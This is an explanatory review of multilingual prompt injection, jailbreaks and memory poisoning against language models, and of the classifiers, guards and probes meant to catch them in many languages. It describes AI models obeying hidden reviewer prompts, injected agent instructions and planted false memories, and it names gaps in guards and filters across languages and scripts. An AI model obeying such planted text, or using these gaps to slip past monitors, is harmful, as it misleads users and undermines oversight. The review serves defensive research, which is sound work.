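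Vo and colleagues also planted a translation of the search query itself, with no instruction. In Swahili, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's rate of inflated ratings from 22% to 26%, almost as much as the English query did (27%). The model could apparently connect the Swahili words with an English query, yet a Swahili instruction did not raise its ratings. The model may understand some Swahili but be less likely to follow instructions in it. However, a search query is short and may contain names that are the same in both languages, so it is probably easier to understand than an instruction.

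According to *Publish to Perish* (2025), several research papers posted online in 2025 contained hidden text meant to influence an AI reviewer. In *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025) tested this kind of attack on 484 papers accepted by a leading machine learning conference. They added white text to the first page telling the reviewer to reject the paper, either in English or in a machine translation, and had a small Llama 3 model score each version out of 10.

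The English instruction lowered the average score by 6.2 points, the Japanese one by 5.2 and the Chinese one by 4.2. The decision became harsher for 99% of papers in English and Japanese and for 88% in Chinese. The Arabic instruction lowered the average score by only 0.05 points and made the decision harsher for 20% of papers.

Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model follows instructions less reliably in Arabic, but a technical fault could also explain the result. Software that extracts text from PDF files can scramble Arabic, which runs from right to left, and the study reports no check that the instruction reached the model intact. Some text must have reached the model, because its decision changed for 37% of papers even though it ran without randomness. But the decisions became more lenient almost as often as they became harsher, as one might expect from garbled text. The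 results for Qwen3-32B show that Arabic instructions can work on other models.

In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) tested agents instead of judges. They wrote 176 attacks in English, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and a mixture of English and Kurdish, and planted them in the data that agents read during tasks such as banking and booking travel. Their detector monitors the agent's actions, not the text, and raises an alarm if, for example, the agent tries to pay an unapproved account. The table gives the share of attacks that raised an alarm.

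| Language of the attack | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.3% | 42.2% | 26.6% | 26.6% |
| Arabic | 39.1% | 35.9% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Kurdish | 34.4% | 39.1% | 24.3% | 24.7% |
| English–Kurdish mix | 32.8% | 39.1% | 26.6% | 26.2% |

These figures are a rough guide to how often an attack got an agent to do something suspicious, since the detector raised no alarms in 485 harmless runs on GPT-4o-mini. They are not attack success rates, because an agent can set off the alarm without completing what the attacker wanted. On every model, English attacks set off the alarm at least as often as attacks in any other language, but the differences were only about two percentage points on Llama and DeepSeek. The gap between English and Kurdish was statistically significant only for GPT-4o-mini. The study reports that gap as 6.4 points, but the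 rates in the table imply 10.9.

Rassul and Rashid suggest that tokenization contributes to the gap, because one of OpenAI's tokenizers splits Kurdish into 3.87 times as many tokens as English. They did not test this explanation. They also give no success rates by language, and their overall rates conflict. By one count, GPT-5-mini carried out 125 of the attacks, but another table lists its success rate as zero.

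### English instructions in documents in other languages

An attacker may not need to write in Amharic to target Amharic speakers. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that remember facts about their users between conversations. They planted text in documents to make an assistant save a false memory, such as a preference for a certain brand. That memory could influence the assistant's answers long after the user had closed the document. They counted an attack as successful if the assistant saved a memory with the meaning the attacker intended.

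Most of the experiments used English documents, but one used 200 documents in 20 other languages, ten per language. The languages included Amharic, Burmese, Igbo and Somali as well as Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. The attack text stayed in English. The table compares the attack's success rates on these documents with its success rates on 500 English documents, both without and with a defense. The defense combined an instruction to the assistant not to follow requests in a document to save memories with markers around the document's text. In the defended tests, the attacker had adapted the attack to this kind of defense.

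| Model | English documents, no defense | Other languages, no defense | English documents, defended | Other languages, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 99.0% | 26.4% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 87.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 95.5% | 56.4% | 54.0% |

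Without a defense, the language of the document made almost no difference to how vulnerable five of the six models were. Kimi K2.6 was somewhat less vulnerable when documents were not in English, but a simpler attack, which hid the false memory in a fake user review, succeeded more often against it in those documents (73.5%) than in English ones (62.8%). The English set included emails, court cases and computer code, while nearly all the other documents were BBC news articles, so small differences in either direction are weak evidence about the effect of language.

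The defense also worked about as well in other languages as in English, except on GPT-5.4, where the adapted attack succeeded almost twice as often in other languages. The original attack succeeded less often against the same defense on GPT-5.4 when the documents were in other languages (13.0%) than when they were in English (16.0%).

Pulipaka and colleagues report results for each model but not for each language. For the most vulnerable models, the totals limit how much the languages can differ. The attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded 99.5% of the time, failing on one document out of 200, so it must have worked on at least nine of the ten documents in every language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted about a third of the attacks, so its results could vary widely between languages. A breakdown by the study's resource tiers would be of limited use because the study classifies Korean as low-resource and Swahili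 as mid- or high-resource, roughly the reverse of most safety studies.

These results suggest that a model's poor command of a language does little to protect people who use that language. An English paragraph in an Amharic article would look odd to a human reader, but the assistants mostly followed the instructions in it. An attacker can also make such text invisible on the page.

### Instruction and document in the same language

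In *MIPIAD*, Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026) compared attacks entirely in English with attacks entirely in Bangla, with the user's request in the same language as the attack. They tested seven open models on emails, tables, questions, abstracts and code. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded on average 31.1% of the time in English and 26.0% in Bangla.

English attacks worked better on four of the models and Bangla attacks on three. One of those three, BLOOMZ, completed only about 12% of ordinary tasks, so its result is weak evidence. The largest gap was in BanglaLLaMA, a version of Llama adapted to Bangla, where 41.1% of English attacks succeeded, compared with 26.0% of Bangla ones. This suggests that comprehension isn't the only factor, since a model built for Bangla would otherwise have been one of the easiest to attack in Bangla.

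Translation quality may explain part of this. Muhtadi and Tazwar machine-translated the attacks into Bangla, which they say may preserve the instructions less faithfully than a human writer would. Some attacks disguise their instructions with ciphers or emoji, which a translation program could easily spoil. Attacks written by a fluent Bangla speaker might work better.

Madhusudhanan (2026), in *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish*, avoided this problem by checking every prompt by hand. (Tanglish is Tamil mixed with English, usually in Latin letters.) The experiment tested Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, on eight scenarios in each language, with its reasoning switched on and off. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 16 runs in English, 1 of 16 in Tamil and 5 of 15 in Tanglish. Madhusudhanan warns that these samples are too small to compare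 languages. Even if all the runs were independent, a gap as wide as that between English and Tamil would arise by chance about one time in six.

Madhusudhanan could read the model's written reasoning in 20 of the attacked runs, some of them in Tamil, and the model noticed the planted instruction in all 20. In 17 runs it planned to ignore the instruction and did, so the failure of those attacks can't be explained by the model missing the instruction. In the other three it decided to obey, even though in two of them it had recognized that the text came from an untrusted source.

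### When the user writes in another language

In one experiment, attacks on an agent succeeded more often when the user's task was not in English. In *MAPS*, Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) translated the agent's tasks into 11 languages, including German, Arabic and Hindi, but left its tools and other materials in English. The attacks included planted instructions, false memories and attempts to make the agent misuse its tools. With GPT-5-mini as the underlying model, the attacks succeeded 32.7% of the time in English and 47.3% on average in the other languages. The older Qwen-2 was also more vulnerable outside English, by 8.8 percentage points.

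The cause of the increase is unclear because the study is inconsistent about whether the attacks were translated. One passage says the attack text was preserved exactly, but another attributes the result to translated attacks. If the attacks stayed in English, the user's language alone made the agent easier to hijack, perhaps because the attacker's instructions were now the part of the input in the model's strongest language. If Hofman and colleagues translated the attacks, translation made them stronger, whereas it made most of the attacks in the Gemini test weaker.

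Hofman and colleagues also translated the tasks back into English before the agent saw them. The success rate fell to 40.4%, still 7.7 points higher than for the original English. The agent was reading English by then, so the remaining increase more likely comes from changes in wording over two rounds of translation than from the deeper limits in cross-language reasoning that Hofman and colleagues infer. Language itself would then account for slightly less than half of the original increase.

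The user's language could plausibly still have some effect, since the closed models that Nawal and colleagues tested were less careful with harmful requests in lower-resource languages.

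## Guards that read text

A guard can stop an attack that would have fooled the model, but only if it recognizes the attack in the language it is written in. The requirements for doing so depend on how the guard works.

An injection classifier learns from labelled examples of attacks and ordinary text. To detect the bakery's sentence in Swahili, it needs an underlying model that can process Swahili, and training examples that are in Swahili or similar enough for the same patterns to apply. A content guard looks for harmful material rather than attempts to take control of a model. It must also be able to process the language, and its classifications must reflect what counts as harmful where people speak it.

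A developer can also turn a general-purpose model into a guard by asking it whether a message is an attack or whether an agent's next action is safe. This takes no extra training, but the model must understand the language, and its instructions may have to cover that language explicitly. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes such a guard, which stops confidential material from leaking through coding assistants. About a third of its test prompts were in Korean, and the most useful change during development was a rule about the markings Korean documents use for restricted information.

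A similarity filter compares each message with a library of known attacks. It uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector representing its meaning. The library can stay in English if the model gives a text and its translations similar vectors. Filters and classifiers that produce a score also need a suitable threshold, and checking for false alarms requires harmless text in each language.

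### Classifiers trained on attacks

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, compared detectors on 30 jailbreak prompts and 30 harmless ones, each in English and ten other languages, including Bengali, Burmese and Swahili. Across all 11 languages, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier trained on attacks in several languages, caught 52.7% of the jailbreaks. GPT-5, asked only whether each prompt was safe, caught 99.7%. Going by the published figures, GPT-5 also flagged about 9% of the harmless prompts, and Prompt Guard about 3%.

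Adding translations to the English training examples raised the share of jailbreaks caught by DeBERTa, a small model, from 47.3% to 97.0%. Jiang and colleagues' own detector, which also learns to represent jailbreaks similarly across languages, caught 97.3%. When they left one language at a time out of its training, it still caught at least 93% of the jailbreaks in each omitted language except Burmese, where it caught 83%.

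This suggests that a classifier doesn't need attack examples in every language, but the test was fairly easy because the training and test prompts came from the same collection. The detector's version of DeBERTa was also trained mainly on English text, so it probably can't extract much meaning from Burmese or Telugu. It may instead have learned features that survive translation, such as the length and layout of typical jailbreak prompts, which would be less useful against a new style of attack.

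A classifier can work better in another language than in English. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard trained on examples that were about 40% English. It caught 95.2% of the harmful prompts in one Russian test set and 91.7% in the English counterpart, but it did at least as well in English on four of the seven such pairs.

These tests mostly concern what users write. Muhtadi and Tazwar instead built a detector for instructions planted in documents, using the same English and Bangla material as in their attack experiments. They trained a small Qwen model and combined its score with one based on short sequences of characters. The test attacks came from different categories than the training attacks. In the table, the false-positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy figures, and the last column gives the difference in F1 between English and Bangla.

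| Detector | F1 | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 0.89 | 97.9% | about 53% | 0.07 |
| Qwen with character sequences | 0.92 | 89.2% | about 11% | 0.05 |
| DeBERTa, English only | 0.83 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |

The combined detector is clearly the best of these, but its 11% false-positive rate is far too high for most uses. The F1 scores are high partly because attacks made up about five-sevenths of the test set. DeBERTa scored 0.83 by flagging everything, which also made its results almost identical in the two languages. A small gap between languages therefore doesn't show that a detector works in both.

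Muhtadi and Tazwar then used the combined detector to protect seven models, adding a warning to the model's instructions whenever the detector flagged a text. The average attack success rate fell by 9.9 percentage points in English, to 21.2%, but by only 5.8 points in Bangla, to 20.2%. The difference was largest for Qwen3.5-9B, where the rate fell from 41.1% to 10.7% in English and from 45.0% to 32.7% in Bangla. Some of the remaining attacks may have succeeded because the model ignored the warning, not because the detector missed them. The detector might also do worse against attacks written by Bangla speakers, since machine translation can leave patterns that make detection easier.

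### Content guards in African languages

Harmful and harmless messages are harder for content guards to tell apart when they concern the same subject. *AfriGuard* includes about 1,000 test prompts in each of ten African languages, with two harmful and two harmless prompts for most scenarios. In one scenario about fundraising for refugees, a harmless prompt asks how to register a charity and a harmful one asks for help with a fraudulent appeal. Native speakers labelled the prompts and corrected the machine translations.

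Nearly half of the content guards had an average F1 of 53.1% or lower in the African languages. Random guessing would score about the same, because the study averages F1 over the harmful and harmless classes, which are about equally common. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while the other guards tended to flag harmless ones. Google's ShieldGemma scored higher with 9 billion parameters than with 27 billion, so larger guards were not necessarily better.

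General-purpose models did better than the specialized guards. Most commercial ones made few errors of either type, and AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, an open model with extra training in African languages, reached 90.6%. This suggests that a model's ability in the language can matter more than specialized safety training. A guard with only 270 million parameters was competitive with models up to 30 times larger. It was built on a model adapted to African languages and trained on the project's data. The comparison favors this guard because its training and test prompts came from the same process.

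A commercial model used to judge harmful text may fail to return a usable judgment. When the project asked such models to grade other models' answers to unsafe prompts, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed in 5.2% of cases in English and 36.3% in the African languages, while GPT-5.6 Sol almost never failed. A company that used Gemini as a guard would have to decide how to treat a missing judgment, and that decision would affect speakers of African languages most.

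### Similarity to known attacks

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested a filter with a library, or codebook, of 13,811 English attack prompts. The filter converts an incoming message *x* into a vector *f(x)* and compares it with the vector *c* of every prompt in the library *C*. All the vectors have length 1, so *f(x)*·*c*, calculated in the same way as *w*·*h* in a probe, is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The message's score is its similarity to the closest known attack:

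s(x) = max f(x)·c, over all c in C

The filter blocks the message if the score reaches a threshold. It needs no translation or further training.

The study used four sets of English prompts and their translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The table gives detection rates for the main embedding model on the Google Translate versions, with thresholds chosen to keep the false-positive rate at or below 1%.

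| Test set | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the library | 25.6% | 22.2% | 22.8% | 21.1% |
| Other injection prompts | 91.9% | 85.3% | 87.7% | 82.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Nvidia's Aegis 2.0 | 3.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 6.4% |

Translation lowered the detection rate slightly on three of the sets, but the type of attack mattered far more than the language. The filter worked well on the second set, where most attacks followed familiar templates. Aegis contains a wide variety of harmful requests, and the filter caught almost none of them, even in English. Its AUROC there was about 0.6 in every language, so changing the threshold would not have helped much. Even on unseen prompts from the collection that supplied the library, it missed about three-quarters of the attacks.

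All four languages have a great deal of text online. In a language the embedding model handles poorly, translations of known attacks might not be close to the English originals, and the filter could miss them.

Another experiment in the study shows why the threshold matters. On the first test set, the filter flagged 98% of attacks and 80% of harmless prompts in English, compared with 83% and 46% in Arabic. If both languages had the same threshold, as seems likely, translation lowered the scores of both attacks and harmless prompts. Alanova and colleagues also report that the filter prevented 96.2% of successful jailbreaks on this set. That figure is hard to reconcile with a detection rate below 26%, and probably reflects a looser threshold with many more false alarms.

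### Guards that judge an agent's next action

A guard for an agent can check each action before the agent takes it, using the user's request and a record of the work so far. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tests whether the language of the request affects the guard's verdict. Its benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, has 1,220 recorded steps, 352 of them unsafe, from agents doing banking, travel and office tasks.

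The benchmark translates the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic and leaves everything else unchanged, including any injected instructions, so the correct verdict stays the same. It measures whether a guard still recognizes an unsafe action when a trusted user writes in another language, but it can't show whether a guard would recognize an injected instruction in Swahili. Both authors work at Kontext, a security company that may have a commercial interest in showing that guards have weaknesses. They registered their main hypothesis in advance and published every verdict.

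A guard's verdicts can change for reasons unrelated to language. To measure this, Demirkiran and Ernstberger included a placebo that changed only the spaces in the request, and six English rewordings, one of which only added typing errors. For guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed under translation minus the percentage that changed under the placebo.

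| Guards | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five general-purpose models | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Four models trained to judge agents | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| All nine | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The effect was larger in languages with less data. Rewording alone doesn't seem to explain it, because rewording the request in English changed at most 1.4% of any general-purpose guard's verdicts beyond the placebo rate. The guards trained to judge agents were the most sensitive, perhaps because so much of their training was in English.

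A changed verdict can be an improvement. ShieldAgent, one of the specialized guards, changed 12.1% of its verdicts in Swahili, the most of any guard in any language. But it blocked 43.8% of harmless steps in English, and that rate was 3.8 to 7.6 percentage points lower in the other languages, with no clear loss of detection.

Every statistically significant loss of detection was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The worst case was Nemotron Nano 9B, whose detection rate fell by 3.1 percentage points in German, 4.5 in French and 7.4 in Amharic. It had caught only 54.0% of unsafe steps in English, so it missed more than half in Amharic. Qwen 3.5 9B's detection rate fell by 3.1 points in Swahili.

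Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters detected attacks no less often in other languages than in English, but most of them blocked more harmless steps. For Nemotron 3.5 30B, the false-positive rate rose by 4.7 points in German and 5.0 in Amharic, but barely changed in French or Swahili. Qwen 3.8 27B blocked slightly fewer harmless steps in most of the languages. These changes matter less than the guards' high false-positive rates in English, which were already 33.8% for Nemotron 3.5 30B and 35.0% for Qwen 3.8 27B.

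Demirkiran and Ernstberger describe the relationship with size as a tendency, and part of it may come from how readily the guards blocked steps in English. The guards with the clearest losses of detection caught between 41% and 86% of unsafe steps in English. Two guards with only 4 billion parameters, Qwen 3.5 4B and AgentDoG, caught 99% and 100%, and neither lost any detection under translation, but both also blocked a large share of harmless steps. A guard that blocks this readily is less likely to let an attack through when translation slightly shifts its judgment.

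The error rates of the three strongest models were nearly stable across languages. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had no significant change in either error rate, and GLM 5.2's only significant change was a 1.1-point fall in false positives in French. Only Gemini was tested in Swahili and Amharic, and it gave the same verdicts when the request was removed. The record of the agent's work was apparently enough for it to judge each step, so its stability is not evidence that it understands requests in those two languages. Gemini had also produced the translations, and nobody on the team could read Swahili or Amharic.

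Small average changes can hide serious problems with particular requests. When one request for a hotel recommendation in Paris was translated into Turkish, the guard TS-Guard went from blocking 12% of the steps to blocking 92%, which would make the agent almost useless for that request. The benchmark has only 58 distinct requests, so a few like this can strongly affect the averages, and the study's confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

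Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest two explanations for the changes. Agents often restate the user's request as they work, and these restatements stayed in English when the request was translated. Some guards changed their verdicts more often when there was a restatement, as if reacting to the mismatch. This could be partly an artifact of the benchmark, since an agent that had really received a request in Turkish might have restated it in Turkish. The guards that blocked more harmless steps mostly changed their verdicts less often when there was a restatement. They may have treated a request in another language as suspicious when nothing else in the record confirmed it. The study did not test remedies, such as translating the request into English before the guard reads it.

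### Languages covered by commercial filters

Many companies rent a guard from a cloud provider instead of building one. Providers list the languages their filters cover, but coverage can mean anything from training the filter on a language to giving it a basic test in that language.

AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, in the edition for Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, has the longest list of supported languages. The newer tier of its filter for prompt attacks covers more than 80 languages and script variants. AWS has tuned and tested the filter for 17 of them, including Arabic, Hindi and Vietnamese, and has only tested it for the others, including Bengali and Swahili. The older tier covers only English, French and Spanish.

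AWS's list of supported languages for its prompt attack filter omits Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba, Zulu and Hindi written in Latin letters. The list for another AWS filter, which blocks topics the customer chooses, includes all of these except Yoruba. Customers therefore have to check each filter separately, especially as AWS warns that its guardrails are "ineffective" in unsupported languages.

Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* documentation lists eight languages in which the company trained and tested its models: Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* from June 2025 list the same eight plus Korean for the injection and jailbreak filter, but mention only testing, not training. Both companies say that their filters may work in other languages with varying quality. Google Cloud made a newer version of its filters the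 default in September 2026, so the language coverage may have changed.

The type of attack matters as well as the language. Microsoft has separate shields for user prompts and for documents such as emails, where the bakery's sentence would be. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines prompt attacks as user prompts, so a customer can't assume that the filter will detect instructions in an email just because it supports the email's language.

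A filter's setup can also cause it to miss messages. Until a change in 2026, Google's filter skipped a request if the developer had specified a different language from the one the filter detected, according to Google Cloud. If a service labelled every message as English, the filter could therefore have skipped a message in Swahili.

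## What languages share inside a model

An English-trained probe can work in Swahili only if the model represents harmful requests similarly in the two languages. Researchers have mostly used ordinary text to study how languages share representations. They find that a model's middle layers represent meaning in a form that languages partly share, while the first and last layers are more tied to the language of the text. This makes it plausible, but not certain, that an English-trained probe would work in other languages.

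### From words to meaning and back

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied Llama-2, a family of open models whose training text was about 90% English. In one task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations and had to translate a fifth, such as *fleur* (flower). To see which words the model's intermediate layers pointed to, they used the logit lens. A model normally turns its last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token, and the logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer.

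In the largest version, which has 80 layers, the logit lens showed no sensible word in the first 40. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was more likely than the Chinese one, even though neither the question nor the answer was in English. The Chinese word became more likely only in the last ten layers. The results were similar for translation into German, French and Russian.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because of the training data. They think it is too simple to say that the model translates everything into English and back. Much of each middle-layer vector points in directions that hardly affect the choice of the next token, so the English word is only part of what the vector represents. The logit lens can't show what the rest of the vector contains, and a probe may well depend on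 it.

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations through four models and measured the cosine similarity between each pair's vectors at every layer. Because unrelated sentences can also have similar vectors, the researchers subtracted the average similarity of pairs that didn't match. Translations were more similar than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. The researchers call the space that languages share a semantic hub, after a theory about how the human brain stores meaning.

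The hub's dominant language depends on the training data. When Llama models processed Chinese text, the vectors in their middle layers were closer to English words than to Chinese ones. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, they were closer to Chinese words even when the text was English. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, showed no clear dominant language, but its vectors for translations were still similar. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a similar result for models retrained with different proportions of English. Shared representations therefore don't seem to require a dominant language.

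Wu and colleagues also altered the activations during processing. Changes based on English predictably affected the model's output for other kinds of input, so models seem to use the shared space. But their comparison of translated sentences covered only English and Chinese, two of the languages with the most text online.

### Features that several languages share

A similarity score for whole vectors doesn't reveal which parts of them agree. A sparse autoencoder can help with this. It is a small network, trained separately from the language model, that approximates each activation vector *h* as a sum:

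h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature in the current text. There may be tens of thousands of features, but training keeps most strengths at zero, so only a few are active at once. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most strongly. One feature might respond to plural nouns and another to mentions of disease.

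Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same core features for smallness and oppositeness when researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in different languages. These features led to a representation of largeness, which the model then put into the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Most of the published studies test probes on small open models, so their results may understate how well probes would transfer between languages in larger ones. However, Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

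How much languages share may also depend on the length of the text. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), Jermyn and Gurnee describe a preliminary experiment with English paragraphs and their French translations. The last sentences of a paragraph and its translation tended to have more active features in common than the first sentences, while the last sentences of unrelated paragraphs tended to have fewer in common. They think the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text. If so, a probe trained on English might work less well on a one-line request in another language than on a long message.

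Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, provide the evidence most relevant to probes. They trained linear probes on the middle layer of two open models to detect grammatical properties such as plural number and past tense, with a separate probe for each of up to 23 languages. They identified the 32 sparse-autoencoder features that most influenced each probe. For some properties, languages shared up to half of these features, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

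When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the probes' average performance on Llama-3-8B fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 67%. Probes trained separately in each language therefore depended largely on the same features. But the autoencoders were trained mostly on English text, so they may have lacked features specific to other languages. Grammar is also simpler than harmfulness, which depends on the purpose of a request.

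Models seem to develop shared features for meaning late in training. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) examined a small English and Japanese model at six points during training. At first, most features responded to apparently random fragments of text in both languages. Features specific to one language then became more common, followed by features that responded to the same meaning in both. A model may never reach this last stage for a language with little training text, though the researchers didn't test this.

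Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* is the widest survey, covering 61 languages in a model with 3.35 billion parameters. About 76% of the features in a late-middle layer were active across many languages and scripts, while 6% were specific to one script and 1.4% to one language. A feature can be active in many languages without representing the same thing in each, so these figures are limited evidence of shared meaning. The training data for the autoencoders that identified the features also left out six African languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Zulu.

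An average token activated about 645 features in Irish, 143 in English and 90 in Gujarati. Cohere Labs does not know why the counts differ, and warns against treating them as a measure of quality. The differences could still affect a detector that adds up active features, because its totals might be higher in one language than in another regardless of content.

### Tokenizers, scripts and rare languages

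A tokenizer splits text into tokens. Its vocabulary usually consists of character sequences that were common in its training text, so a common English word is often one token, while a word in a less common language may need several. A tokenizer's fertility for a language is the average number of tokens it produces per word. Wendler and colleagues started from common Chinese words that were single tokens and whose English translations were too. Llama-2's tokenizer encoded 55% of the French translations as single tokens, 43% of the German ones and 13% of the Russian ones.

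When fertility is high, the early layers have to combine more pieces of each word before the model can represent its meaning. High fertility can also affect probes that average over tokens. Suppose a tokenizer uses 1.3 tokens per word in English and 5 in Amharic. A ten-word English instruction would make up about 9% of the tokens in an email with 100 other English words, but only 2.5% if the other words were in Amharic. The instruction would then have much less influence on the average, even if the model represented both languages equally well.

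Fertility, or how finely the tokenizer splits a language, doesn't explain everything. In Tiny Aya, it was only weakly related to the number of active features, and in the opposite direction from what one might expect.

Serbian is unusually well suited to testing the effect of script, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and software can convert one to the other exactly. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian to study Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model. Karne measured the overlap between two texts as the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in either. If each text has ten active features and six are the same, the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43.

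The average overlap was 0.73 between the two Serbian scripts and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian when both were in Cyrillic. An English sentence and a reworded Russian version had an overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The English-Russian overlap rose to 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. The overlap between the Serbian scripts was almost unrelated to the difference in their token counts.

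Karne then tested individual features. Researchers often use a language model to label features, based on the texts that activate them most. A feature labelled "political leaders" should be active whenever a sentence is about political leaders, whatever its language. Karne used features whose labels described content and that were active for both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version. The table shows how often these features were inactive for other versions of the same sentence.

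| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed the meaning about four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English. Karne selected only features that were active in both English and Russian, which exaggerates this gap but doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts. The scripts differed little at layer 16 but clearly at layer 53. Cyrillic is probably rarer in the training data, because an estimated 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin letters.

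The table also suggests a risk in choosing a probe's layer with English data alone. At deeper layers, the features became more reliable in English and less reliable in Serbian, so the layer that looks best in English could be the worst for Serbian. Karne notes that when one feature is inactive, a more general one may be active instead. A probe that combines many features might therefore lose less than these figures suggest.

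*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports much less sharing between scripts. In Llama-3.2-1B, romanized text activated largely different features from the same text in its usual script, at every layer, and didn't resemble English either. The study looked at features associated with particular languages, which are less likely to be shared than the full set Karne measured, and it used a far smaller model. Karne also points out that Serbian speakers use both scripts, while romanized text in many other languages is rare. The results are therefore compatible and suggest that an unfamiliar script is a bigger problem than a second familiar one. This would fit Ifebi and colleagues' finding that romanized Korean and Hindi requests nearly always got past refusal training.

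*The Latin Substrate* (2026) describes text in Latin letters as spread widely across the activation space and text in other scripts as more tightly clustered. If one of these clusters lies away from the English examples used to train a probe, the probe's scores for text in that cluster could be consistently too high or too low.

### Shifted and weakened scores

A simple model shows what these findings could mean for a probe. Suppose the average activation vector for harmless requests in some language is *c*, and the vectors for harmful requests differ from it on average by *d*. A linear probe with weights *w* and constant *b* then gives scores of the form:

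score = m + a·y + noise

Here *y* is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, *m* = *w·c* + *b* is the typical harmless score, and *a* = *w·d* is the average gap between harmful and harmless scores. The weights come from English and stay the same across languages, but *c* and *d* can change, so *m* and *a* can too.

A change in *m* shifts all the scores, as in the earlier example of ten messages, while a fall in *a* makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart. The numbers in the table are invented. The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2 unless the table gives another.

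| Language | m | a | Attacks caught | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 4 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.998 |
| Shifted | −2 | 4 | 50.0% | 0.003% | 0.998 |
| Shifted, threshold 0 | −2 | 4 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.998 |
| Weakened | 0 | 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.76 |
| Weakened, threshold −1 | 0 | 1 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 0.76 |

Changing the threshold fully restores the probe's performance in the shifted language, but no threshold does so in the weakened language. There, a threshold low enough to catch 97.7% of attacks also flags 84.1% of harmless requests.

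AUROC distinguishes the two problems because it doesn't depend on *m*. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one has a mean of *a* and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUROC is Φ(a/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The detection rate can be the same for both problems. If *m* and *a* were both 1, the probe would catch 50% of attacks at the original threshold, as it does in the shifted language, but its AUROC would be only 0.76.

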